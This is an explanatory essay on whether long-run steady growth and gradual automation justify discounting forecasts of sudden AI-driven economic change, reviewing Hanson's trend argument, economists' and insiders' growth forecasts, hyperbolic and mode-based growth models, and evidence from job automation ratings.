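# Do long-run trends in automation and economic growth justify ignoring predictions of sudden AI-driven change?

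## The argument from steady trends, and what it has to show

Income per head in the leading economy has grown by roughly 2% a year for about 150 years, while machines have gradually taken over human work. Defenders of the argument from steady trends infer that forecasts of sudden change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) in the next few years deserve little weight. The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, has defended this view most persistently. His critics answer that growth stayed steady because earlier machines always left people with work that only people could do, and that AI could change this.

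Income per head here means inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP) divided by population. Some of its growth comes from more labour and some from more capital, such as machines and buildings. Economists attribute the rest to total factor productivity (TFP), which they cautiously treat as a measure of better technology and methods. Automation happens when a machine or software takes over a task that people used to do. Most jobs contain many tasks, so a lot of automation can happen without any occupation disappearing.

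### The premises

Hanson argued, in a discussion that Econlib (2011) excerpted, that many decades of automation have shown us its rate, which is "slow, methodical". He saw no nearby threshold beyond which a flood of automation would come.

1. Output per person in the leading economy has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years.
2. Automation has been gradual over the same period.
3. Earlier alarms about sudden automation were wrong.
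4. Therefore one can set aside predictions of sudden change in the near future.

Unlike the claims about growth and automation, which rest on measurement, the claim about alarms rests more on counting past episodes. Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All* quotes a post in which Hanson observes that each boom in automation brings loud predictions of mass job loss, which then fail. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he counts four cycles since 1900, including the present one, in which the stock market and enthusiasm for automation rose together. He left graduate school in 1984 to join an earlier boom as an AI researcher, and says he believed the hype. Banks reason similarly. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* reports that Goldman Sachs wrote that predictions of a shrinking need for human labour have "a long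 history but a poor track record".

But three completed booms are a small sample. The failed alarms were also mainly about jobs, and a wrong prediction of mass unemployment does not test a prediction about growth.

This kind of reasoning takes an outside view. It forecasts from how similar cases turned out, without modelling the details of the present one. The set of similar cases is called the reference class. An inside view instead forecasts from a causal account of the present case. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson challenged people who expect human-level AI soon by asking whether they would still predict it from the outside view alone.

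The four steps above therefore depend on an unlisted premise, that the present boom belongs in the same reference class as the earlier ones. Hanson defends this premise. He told AI Impacts that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a real jump, but no larger than others in 70 years of computing. He writes about the current boom that he no longer tracks the technical details as he once did, and that he does not need to. This is consistent with his position, but his critics challenge it because technical details might be what puts a case into a different class. Some people who broadly share his expectations attach a condition. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* defends the comparison with electricity and other past technologies "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for instance through AI systems that improve AI systems.

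Hanson also doesn't think the trend will last forever. The Econlib blogger replied to him in 2011 that the early part of a long S-curve can look like a straight line. Hanson answered in the comments that he expected "a speedup and a big sudden effect" within a century, but that the world was not close to it. So he disagrees with people alarmed about AI over timing. A steady past is weaker evidence about when a speedup will come than about whether steady trends are normal.

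### Sudden change in what?

A jump in what AI can do does not immediately raise economic output, because firms first have to buy a capable system, reorganise around it and satisfy regulators. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a school of thought whose members accept that AI may prove as important as electricity but, because of this delay, expect its effects to arrive gradually.

The clearest evidence that informed people hold both beliefs at once comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with proven records and members of the public. The survey described three levels that AI might reach by 2030 and asked respondents to judge capability, not adoption. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots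 can help in any home or factory. A capability counted only if the system matched humans on cost and reliability.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarizes a survey that the institute largely ran. On average, economists gave a 61% chance to the moderate or rapid scenario, including 14% for the rapid one. Yet the median respondent in every group, including AI company employees, expected US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with official and private baselines of 1.7 to 2.0%. When Karger and colleagues asked economists to assume the rapid scenario, the economists' growth forecast rose only to 3.5%, a rate with precedents in the decades after the Second World War.

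One can therefore expect the trend to continue without being sceptical about the technology. But the survey gives the argument less independent support than it seems to, because the economists' reasons for staying near the trend included historical base rates and the usual course of earlier technologies. Forecasts made for those reasons apply the argument from steady trends, so they cannot also confirm it.

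### How large a break

Small differences in growth rates compound. At a yearly rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which gives these doubling times.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

A trend break is a lasting change in the growth rate that is too large to be ordinary year-to-year variation. A permanent move from 2% to 3.5% would qualify, and would cut the time output takes to double from 35 years to 20, but it would not count as explosive growth. Definitions of explosive growth vary. The researcher Tom Davidson reserves the term for output growth of at least 30% a year, while others in the debate use thresholds of 10% or 15%. Karger and colleagues use it for any rate far above the recent trend, without giving a number.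 East Asian economies grew at nearly 12% a year at their twentieth-century peaks, while they were catching up with richer countries, so 10% has some precedent, though not in the economy at the frontier. The historical record could therefore be a good reason to doubt predictions of 30% growth but a poor reason to doubt predictions of 4%.

### How far apart the forecasts lie

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), Tom Cunningham collected published estimates of how much AI will add to growth over roughly the decade to 2035. Cunningham is an economist at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. He reports that most economists expect AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points a year, while most AI insiders expect 3 to 30.

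The latest version, a draft of November 2025, has fourteen entries, and ten of them fall within or just below the economists' range. These ten include estimates by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the OECD, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and Goldman Sachs. Two others, one from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and one by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, are somewhat higher. A scenario by Korinek and Donghyun Suh and a model called GATE from the research group Epoch AI are far above the rest.

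| Forecast | Points per year in Cunningham's table | What the estimate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 | US TFP |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | 0.15 | US productivity and GDP |
| IMF (2025) | 0.2 | European productivity |
| OECD (2025) | 0.4–1.3 | Labour productivity in the most exposed countries |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.68–1.3 | Aggregate productivity |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 | US labour productivity |
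| BIS (2024) | 2.5 | Output |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) | 2.8 | Productivity and output |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | 18 | Output, if full automation takes 20 years |
| Epoch AI's GATE (2025) | 30 | World output |

The entries are not strictly comparable. Some concern TFP and others total output, which can rise further because higher productivity draws in investment. The figures of 18 and 30 are whole growth rates, so they should be reduced by two or three percentage points before being compared with the rest. Korinek and Suh also calculate the effects of full automation, which is different from predicting it. Even after these corrections, a large gap remains.

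The split between economists and insiders has exceptions on both sides. Korinek, an academic economist, is an author of two of the four highest entries. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he does not personally predict that US growth will average 30% over the next ten years; he expects such growth to come later. The AI company employees in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave a median forecast of 2.5% for total growth, which suggests that the insiders who publish large numbers do not represent their colleagues' views.

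Most of the distance between the lowest and highest entries comes from assumptions about how much work AI will take over. Acemoglu starts from a 2023 estimate that AI could affect 20% of US tasks. He assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks, and that each saves about 27% of its labour cost. After an allowance for costs other than wages, the gain in TFP is at most 0.71% over the whole decade. Korinek and Suh instead let the range of tasks that machines can do widen every year until nothing is left outside it. Acemoglu's multiplication is hard to fault, but it holds AI's reach close to what language models could do in 2023, and whether that reach will grow is a large part of the dispute. (Karger and colleagues find that their respondents differ more over the economic effects of capable AI than over the pace of AI progress.)

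AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) converted a similar set of forecasts into dollars by applying each growth rate to US GDP. The gap between the highest and lowest forecasts approaches a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) dollars by 2035. This must be a cumulative total, because even at 30% annual growth, US output in 2035 alone would be somewhere above $400 trillion.

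### Three conclusions that people run together

The mildest way to set aside a prediction of sudden change is to treat the trend as the best single forecast. If a budget office must choose one number for growth in 2035, it would be hard to improve on something near 2%, and the steady record and the failed alarms largely justify that choice. But the trend can be the likeliest outcome and still be far below the average one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to growth of 2% a year over the next decade and a 10% chance to growth of 30%. The median forecast is 2%, but the probability-weighted average of the two rates is 4.8%. The expected size of the economy after ten years is about 2.5 times today's, compared with 1.2 times if growth were certain to follow the trend.

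A best guess can't show that a break is very unlikely, because that claim depends on the probabilities of the full range of outcomes. The growth record is only limited evidence that a break is unlikely. If the chance of a break were 0.5% every year, a run of 150 years without one would still occur about 47% of the time (0.995 to the power of 150). An unbroken record is therefore only about twice as probable with no risk as with a 0.5% annual risk. The risk may also have changed over time, since nobody was building AI in 1900.

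In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson also argues that innovation is rarely "lumpy" and consists mostly of many small improvements. He points to locomotive performance, which improved fairly smoothly, and to academic citations, which are spread over many papers instead of concentrated in a few. If AI advances in the same way and still has far to go, an early surprise is much less likely than a constant yearly chance would imply. In 2019 he estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on two further claims, about how AI progresses and how much remains to be done, that growth statistics cannot establish. Citations are also an indirect measure of how lumpy economic effects are, because they record which work academics credit, not how firms use it.

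Acting as if no break will come needs still more justification, because the decision also depends on how much harm a break would do and what early action could achieve. Hanson recognizes this. He told AI Impacts that if AI could arrive all at once and the average wait were two centuries, the chance for next year would be half a percent, which he called "pretty high" and a reason to do something. He favors waiting for other reasons: people will have more knowledge and resources later, and most problems become concrete before it is too late to deal with them.

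The likelihood of a break and the case for acting were also separate questions in July 2026, when more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement calling for preparation now. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the statement, which warns that AI "could" bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. Acemoglu signed it, though his forecast is the smallest in Cunningham's table. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports his reason, which was that AI research should turn towards complementing workers instead of displacing them. Someone could want that whatever growth rate they expected, so his signature does not show that he now expects a break. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad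 that nobody had steered the steam engine. His objection is to the quality of early policy, so it would stand even if a break were fairly likely, but it has less force against measures that are cheap and easy to reverse.

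## The growth record: steady for 150 years, accelerating over 10,000

Economists usually use the United States to represent the frontier, meaning the country or countries with the most advanced technology and the highest output per person. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, plots American output per person since 1870 on a logarithmic scale, where constant percentage growth makes a straight line. The line is very nearly straight, with growth of about 2% a year, enough to multiply income almost twentyfold over 150 years. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, trace the observation to Nicholas Kaldor, who in 1957 identified steady growth of output per person and a steady share of wages in total income as basic facts about industrial economies.

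US growth was somewhat faster in the decades after the Second World War and has been slower lately, but Davidson sees the Great Depression as the only real exception to the steady trend. He adds that the pattern is less striking in England and in Western Europe as a whole. Some of the steadiness therefore comes from choosing the United States, which is easier to do knowing that it became the leading economy.

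Electricity, cars and computers all spread during this period, and none of them caused a lasting change in the growth trend. Similarly, in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum, Robin Hanson found no acceleration in world output from 1950 to 2003 attributable to any particular technology. Computing is the most striking case. In a review of Davidson's report, the economist Benjamin Jones notes that the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year, while American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed.

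The steady growth rate could mean that each of these technologies was too small to matter to the whole economy. It could also mean that each arrived as the gains from earlier ones were fading, and that growth would have dropped below 2% without it. Because both would produce the same growth figures, we can't conclude from the figures that these technologies contributed little.

### How far back the trend can go

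Income per person can't have grown at 2% a year for much longer than it has. Jones puts American income today at about 100 times the level below which people starve. At 2% a year, a hundredfold increase takes about 233 years, so Americans would have been at the starvation threshold in the late 1780s and unable to survive before then. Jones takes this argument from the economist Lant Pritchett and concludes that growth in income per person was close to zero for most of human history.

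Estimates of longer-run growth focus on gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, starts in 10,000 BCE with $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, or four million people living on $400 a year each. By 2019 gross world product had reached about $74 trillion. The growth rate rose too. Davidson reports that in Roodman's data, yearly growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500.

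The two records measure different things, which makes it easy to overstate the conflict between them. The 2% is the growth rate of output per person in one rich country. World output also grows as population rises and poorer countries catch up, and until recently population accounted for nearly all of that growth. Brad DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley, writes in his course notes (*WEEK 2*, 2026) that between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE better technology led to more people rather than better lives. Economists call such an economy Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, because population growth offsets the gains. But growth in output per person has also sped up. Trammell and Korinek chart output per person for the world since 1500, and the curve steepens, partly because countries industrialised at different times. They conclude that near-constant growth "is not a fact of nature".

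### Holding the rate constant

The simplest extrapolation holds the growth rate constant, which would make output per person in the leading economy about 4.3 times as high in 2100 as in 2026. Davidson calls this the standard story, and he counts a gradual slowdown, or a rise in growth to 4%, as versions of it. Most of the published projections to 2100 that he examined reach this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, which their models don't explain. They therefore give no independent reason to expect the trend to continue.

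In the most comprehensive survey of expert opinion Davidson could find, experts forecast, on average, that world output per person would grow 2.1% a year up to 2100. Every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. However, the survey's designers had shown the experts growth rates for 1900 to 2000 but nothing about earlier acceleration, and they didn't ask about outcomes that the experts considered less than 10% likely.

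### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson is known for defending steady trends, and his second theory of growth seems at first to conflict with that. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides two million years of history into a few eras, or modes. Growth is steady within each mode and far faster than in the one before. These are the modes in the version he prefers.

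| Mode | Time for world output to double | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE |

The last row gives a doubling time of six years, but world output in 2000 was doubling only about every 15 years. In Hanson's model, this is because the world was still in the middle of the industrial transition. The model combines an old mode *x* with a new mode *y* through the formula (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). If *a* is 1, the two add up. A larger *a* makes the switch more abrupt, and an *a* close to zero makes it very slow. The best fit for *a* is 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and only 0.094 for industry, which made farming more productive and drew on the workers farming no longer needed.

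To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that the number of times output doubles before the switch, and the factor by which growth speeds up, will resemble those of earlier modes. Past switches shortened the doubling time by a factor of roughly 150 to 240, and another such switch would make the economy double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The dates are much less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasted for as many as an earlier era, in which animal brains grew, the date is 2072. A different way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

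His IEEE Spectrum essay uses simpler numbers, with doubling times of about 250,000, 900 and 15 years and speed-ups of 60 to 250 times. It describes a next mode, perhaps arriving by around 2075, in which output doubles in "a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks, so his range fits the earlier paper's 6.3-year doubling time better.

Hanson thinks most inventions occur within a growth mode and don't change its growth rate, so he can expect little from the present boom in AI and still expect a jump later. In his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, he restates his forecast that within a century or so, the economy will start doubling every month or faster, after a transition of no more than five years.

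The forecast rests on only two transitions between economic modes and one comparison with animal brains. Hanson tested the method by fitting it to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the next century. World output rose 37-fold. His preferred model predicted a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020, and he concluded that the model's timing was less reliable than its growth rates. A simpler model, the sum of four exponentials, predicted a 35-fold rise.

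The preferred model has not predicted growth since 2000 well. Under it, growth should have been climbing towards about 11.6% a year, which doubles output every 6.3 years. By Roodman's count, world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. That is slower than the 15-year doubling time from which Hanson started.

### Hyperbolic growth

The third way to extend the record treats history as one continuous acceleration instead of a series of separate eras, with the economy growing faster as it gets larger. Michael Kremer gave this idea its classic economic form in 1993, using population estimates that went back a million years. In his model, more people have more ideas, and better ideas support a larger population, which then has still more ideas.

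Roodman uses a toy economy to show why ideas matter so much to this loop. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation the economy adds one unit to each input. Doubling only the labour, capital and skills would double output, like building a second copy of the economy. But technology has doubled too, and everyone can use a new idea at once, so output quadruples to 4. In the next generation the economy can add four units to each input instead of one, so every input goes from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold to 36. In the generation after that, output rises 49-fold to 1,764. If technology stood still, or improved at a fixed rate as in the standard models, this acceleration would not happen.

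One equation covers the general case. Let *y* be world output, and let *a* (now an ordinary constant, unrelated to Hanson's) and *b* be fixed:

d*y*/d*t* = *a* · *y*^(1+*b*)

Dividing both sides by *y* gives the growth rate, *g* = *a* · *y*^*b*. If *b* is zero, the growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential. If *b* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. If *b* is 0.5, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 41%.

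To find out how long this can go on, rearrange the equation as d*y*/*y*^(1+*b*) = *a* d*t* and add up both sides from today's output, *y*₀, to infinity. The left side comes to 1/(*b* · *y*₀^*b*), which is a finite number. Dividing it by *a* gives the time remaining:

*T* = 1/(*a* · *b* · *y*₀^*b*) = 1/(*b* · *g*)

Here *g* is today's growth rate. With growth of 3% and *b* = 0.5, output becomes infinite after 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. The same formula applies at every later moment, so we can use it to calculate how the growth rate rises over time.

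| Years from now | Growth per year | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 67 |
| 33 | 6% | 33 |
| 53 | 15% | 13 |
| 60 | 30% | 7 |

For the first three decades growth stays below 6%, which would be hard to distinguish from a good run of ordinary growth. Most of the increase in the growth rate comes in the last ten or fifteen years.

Kremer estimated *b* at about 1 for population. Roodman, in a reply to *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, estimates it at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE. He argues that the exact figure matters less than whether *b* is above zero, because any positive value eventually leads to infinite output. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, has a similar fit, on which an economy growing at 1% a year would reach infinite output in about 200 years. The formula gives the same answer for *b* = 0.5.

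Roodman's main addition was to build random shocks into the equation. Plagues, wars and lucky inventions push output off its path, and each shock carries over into later growth. Roodman fitted the equation to his data and simulated 10,000 possible histories. The real series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When the fitted model starts from 2019 output, the median date of the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that no explosion ever comes is 1 in 10^69. Davidson calculates in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the same model implies a 50% chance of growth of 30% or more by 2043.

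Such a tiny probability cannot be a sensible degree of belief about the real world, because it assumes that the equation is correct and will stay correct. Roodman says that his calculation leaves out uncertainty about the model's structure. He also shows that the equation, when fitted only to data up to 1700, puts actual output in 1820 at the 95th percentile of its predicted distribution. The values for 1870 and 1913 are also surprisingly high, and those since 1990 are surprisingly low, so the smooth curve fits the Industrial Revolution and the last few decades poorly.

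The formula for *T* gives a rough idea of the second problem. If *b* is 0.55 and 28 years remained in 2019, growth in that year should have been about 6.5%. Actual growth was little more than half of that. Putting 3.7% into the formula instead moves the date from 2047 to about 2068. (The formula ignores the random shocks in Roodman's model, so this is only an approximation.)

### Why nobody should take the infinity literally

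An economy on a finite planet can't produce infinite output. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and predicted, apparently in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. When Hanson fitted a hyperbola to world output, the curve reached infinity in 2004.

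The dates also depend heavily on which centuries one extrapolates from. AI Impacts reports that the growth trend from about 0 to 500 CE would reach infinity between 1700 and 2000. The trend from 500 to 1000 CE would reach it around 2100, and the trend from 1300 to 1950 would reach it in the late twentieth century.

Roodman regards the infinity as a sign that the equation stops working beyond a certain range, because something it leaves out becomes important there. For example, the equation treats innovation as a stream of tiny improvements that the whole world adopts at once, whereas real inventions take time to spread. It also leaves out natural resources. When he adds resources that production uses up, the simulated economy takes off, exhausts them and collapses. He concludes only that long-run growth tends towards instability, which could mean a large boom, a crash or both.

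Delay and scarcity rule out an infinite economy but not a very large one. A curve that wrongly predicts infinite output might still correctly predict a rise in growth from 3% to 15%. Whether to trust that prediction depends on how well the historical evidence supports the curve, and that evidence is poor.

### How much anyone knows about ancient growth

Estimates of ancient output are mostly estimates of ancient population. DeLong calculated output from population figures by assuming a simple relation between population growth and income per person. The population figures come from very few sources. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the philosopher William MacAskill's book, found only two serious attempts to estimate world growth over the long run. One was DeLong's, which used Kremer's population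 figures. The other began with Angus Maddison, who relied heavily on a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for everything before 1500. Kremer also used the atlas, so agreement between the two series is weak evidence that either is right.

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines these series along with archaeological data that economists had not used before. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from a single speculative paragraph. He is confident that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost nothing to suggest that this continued a much older acceleration. A single transition fits the evidence at least as well as a hyperbola, which the best-grounded data weakly contradict. He also doubts Kremer's explanation, because newer data can change a key parameter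 enough that the model no longer predicts hyperbolic growth, and because his reading on early agriculture suggested that innovation played a smaller part than Kremer supposed.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted much of this in the discussion under Garfinkel's post but drew a different conclusion. Growth seems faster between 1 and 1500 CE than before, but a 50% error in the estimated population for the year 1 would erase the difference, and the real error could easily be larger. Christiano therefore discarded those centuries. Growth still accelerates over the longest spans, and it accelerates after 1500, where the data are better and a series of separate exponentials fits them badly. A single accelerating curve also has fewer adjustable numbers. He also complained that people believe in distinct revolutions largely because of the same historical guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts.

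England has better records than the world as a whole. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) uses wages and population to estimate productivity there from 1250 to 1870. The Black Death and later plagues halved the population, and wages rose because the survivors had more land each. As the population recovered, wages fell again. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown, the same number of people would have earned more. After 1630, wages and population began to rise together. The paper estimates no productivity growth before 1600, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860.

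These figures fully support neither side. Three centuries of zero growth followed by a start around 1600 looks more like a break than a smooth curve. But the break came long before steam power, and the rise after it took more than two centuries. The English evidence also can't rule out Kremer's very slow growth from 1200 to 1500, which is within the margin of error. And England may have stagnated while other countries advanced.

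Whether growth accelerates smoothly or in episodes matters less for the future than it might seem. Roodman accepts that growth may accelerate in episodes, and he thinks it quite possible that all the episodes are behind us. But he points out that Hanson, who models growth as a series of episodes, also expects very large changes within the next century, and that extending Hanson's reasoning leads to runaway growth, just as the hyperbola does. After Garfinkel's critique, we can no longer claim that ten thousand years of data reveal a law of acceleration, but the record still contains at least one very large increase in the growth rate, whose causes historians dispute.

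### Why growth stopped accelerating

Even if the feedback between people and ideas is real, the leading economy's steady growth rate since the late nineteenth century still needs explaining. Davidson attributes it to a change in birth rates. Until about 1880, higher output led to more people. Then, in the demographic transition, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Output could still pay for more machines and more research, but it no longer led to more researchers. In Davidson's account, machines and technology alone were not enough to keep growth accelerating, so the leading economies settled into a steady rate.

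This explains both records with a single mechanism and implies that the steady trend should last as long as extra output can't produce more minds. AI matters to Davidson because it might restore that link. The date of 1880 is a difficulty, because world population growth kept rising until 1968. The account works only if ideas came mainly from the countries where birth rates fell first, which is plausible for the period but is an extra assumption. Anyone who uses the account to show that the feedback once made growth accelerate over thousands of years must also rely on the poor ancient data.

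For the near future, Davidson gives more weight to the steady growth record, which is recent and well measured. Over longer horizons, he shifts weight towards the 10,000-year record, in which growth accelerated. He thinks a little over a century of steady growth is too short to rule out another increase in the growth rate, but he does not claim that history settles the question.

Jones agrees that growth accelerated a great deal and thinks it matters little whether it did so in a step or along a curve. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so a further tenfold rise to 30% has some precedent. Jones objects that the ratio depends on the ancient growth rate, which nobody knows. If it was 0.03%, the increase was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. The historical evidence firmly supports an increase of about three percentage points, and nobody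 has ever seen one of thirty. If income per person grew 30% a year, people would also be about a thousand times richer in roughly 26 years, whereas all of history so far has raised American income to about 100 times the starvation threshold. Jones expects that the need to replace equipment, resistance from people with something to lose, and tasks that machines can't speed up will prevent such growth.

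In the same exchange, Davidson conceded that the ratio is sensitive and said he would rely on it less. But he asked readers to imagine two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could reach 3%. One says that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%, so another tenfold rise is possible. The other, who reasons as Jones does and turns out to be wrong, says that history supports an increase of only 0.3 percentage points and that an economy doubling every 25 years is absurd.

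Davidson's example is a good reply to anyone who thinks 30% annual growth is too strange to consider. It does little to show that such growth is likely, because a rule that would have worked once may have worked by luck, and the figures he gives the economists in his example come from the same doubtful estimates of early growth. Even if changes in growth are measured in percentage points, as Jones prefers, growth could still rise from 2% to 5%, which would be a trend break by any reasonable definition.

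### A balance that could tip either way

If the steady rate depends on research, it hides a good deal of change. Davidson observes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over about 80 years while growth in output per person has stayed constant. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors documented the pattern in 2020, using measures of research productivity that mostly begin in 1975, though a few begin in 1900. Research effort has grown many times over, and each unit of it now yields a smaller percentage improvement. Manufacturers have kept improving computer chips rapidly, for example, but the improvements cost more and more.

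Economists use this to explain the steady trend in what they call semi-endogenous growth models. In a simple version, the growth rate of technology equals *c* · *R*/*A*^*k*, where *R* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology, *c* is a constant, and *k* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Growth rises with research effort and falls as technology advances, so it stays constant only if research effort grows *k* times as fast as technology. If *k* is 2 and research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 2% a year, and over the long run output per person grows at the same rate.

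On this account, the straight line on the chart results from two large trends that happened to offset each other and may not continue to. If research effort in the example grew by only 1% a year, technology would eventually improve by 0.5% a year. If research effort grew faster than before, technology would also improve faster.

The slowdown could happen without any new invention. Governments and firms can't keep raising the share of people who do research forever, and once they stop, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. Davidson expects population growth to slow over this century, so he considers stagnation highly plausible, as well as the explosive growth his report is better known for. Anyone who forecasts 2% annual growth until 2100 has to explain where the extra researchers will come from.

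## How fast machines have taken over human work

Growth figures measure the combined output of people and machines, so they don't show how the two divided the work. The claim that automation has been gradual needs separate evidence, ideally a yearly count of the tasks that machines took over, but nobody has such a count. In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, a book review for the magazine Reason, Hanson (2015) wished for something similar, a series showing how fast automation had displaced jobs in the past. He wrote that an unusually high and rising rate would be worth noticing. Yet the same review states that the rate "has held pretty steady" through 70 years of falling computer prices, which could only be an impression without the series he wanted.

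### What researchers can count

Statistical agencies count jobs, not the tasks that machines take over. Job totals also mix opposing effects. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, model an economy in which machines take over existing tasks while new tasks appear that people do better. Automation lowers employment and the new tasks raise it. Stable employment could therefore mean that machines took over very little, or that they took over a lot and people found a lot of other things to do. (Economists can infer the share of tasks automated since 1950 from a growth model, but the answer then depends on the model.)

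Spending on machines is easier to measure. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, report that American private investment in software and information-processing equipment peaked at nearly 4.5% of GDP in 2000, fell steeply when the dot-com bubble burst, and has since recovered to a little over 4%. Computing became so much cheaper over those two decades that the same share of GDP bought far more of it, even though the share itself shows no clear trend. Firms also buy a lot of software to help workers rather than replace them. Counts of industrial robots avoid the price problem but leave out the work that software does.

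Ratings of individual jobs and turnover among occupations come closer to the question, though both have serious faults.

### Twenty years of job ratings

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, includes the question "How automated is your current job?", with five possible answers that run up to "completely automated". In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) used 1,505 reports of how automated 832 types of American job were from 1999 to 2019.

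Scholl and Hanson first asked which jobs were the most automated. Pay, employment and two scores that other experts had devised to predict future automation together explained about 15% of the variation in how automated jobs were. The best 25 of 251 job features in O*NET explained about 55%, and once these were included, pay, employment and the expert scores added little. The strongest predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, and another was the importance of repeating the same tasks, both of which are typical of assembly lines.

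Scholl and Hanson then tested whether a new kind of machine had begun to take over work. If it had, average automation should have risen, and different kinds of jobs should have become automated. They found neither. The average did not change significantly in 20 years, and the same features predicted automation at the end as at the beginning. Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, lose pay or workers. Of the six statistical terms that could have revealed such effects, only one was significant, and it linked more automation to more employment. *Economics Letters* later published a shortened version of the paper. In a blog post, *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson dismissed the popular story that a revolution was under way, "at least so far".

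The flat average is the least certain of these results. Scholl and Hanson warn that raters' standards may have drifted, so automation could have increased greatly (the passage is reproduced in Hanson's post *Automation*). A clerk who called her job highly automated in 1999 because she used a spreadsheet might not say so in 2019. The warning matters more because they also found that jobs acquired more of the features that go with automation over the period, enough to raise automation by about a third of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, that would move an average job from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd, but the reported average stayed flat. Either firms left many of these opportunities to automate unused, or raters came to expect more of a machine before they would call a job automated.

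A related study of the same database, Freeman, Ganguli and Handel's *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, makes drift look likely. Most of the ratings come from people who do the job, usually 20 to 40 in each occupation. Between 2005 and 2015, the share who described their job as highly or completely automated fell from 17.4% to 14.3%. Of that 3.1-point fall, 2.9 points happened within occupations, and only 0.6 came from employment shifting away from automated occupations. (A small interaction between the two accounts for the difference.) So people were reporting less automation than others in the same occupation had reported ten years earlier, even though they also reported that their jobs required more knowledge of computers. Probably people stop noticing automation once it is familiar, or a machine takes over part of a job so completely that the worker no longer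 thinks of it as part of the job. It is hard to believe that workers had taken tasks back from machines.

Drift in raters' standards has less effect on the finding about which jobs machines automate. If all raters became stricter together, the ranking of jobs would stay the same. A new kind of machine could still have changed that ranking, but apparently none did up to 2019.

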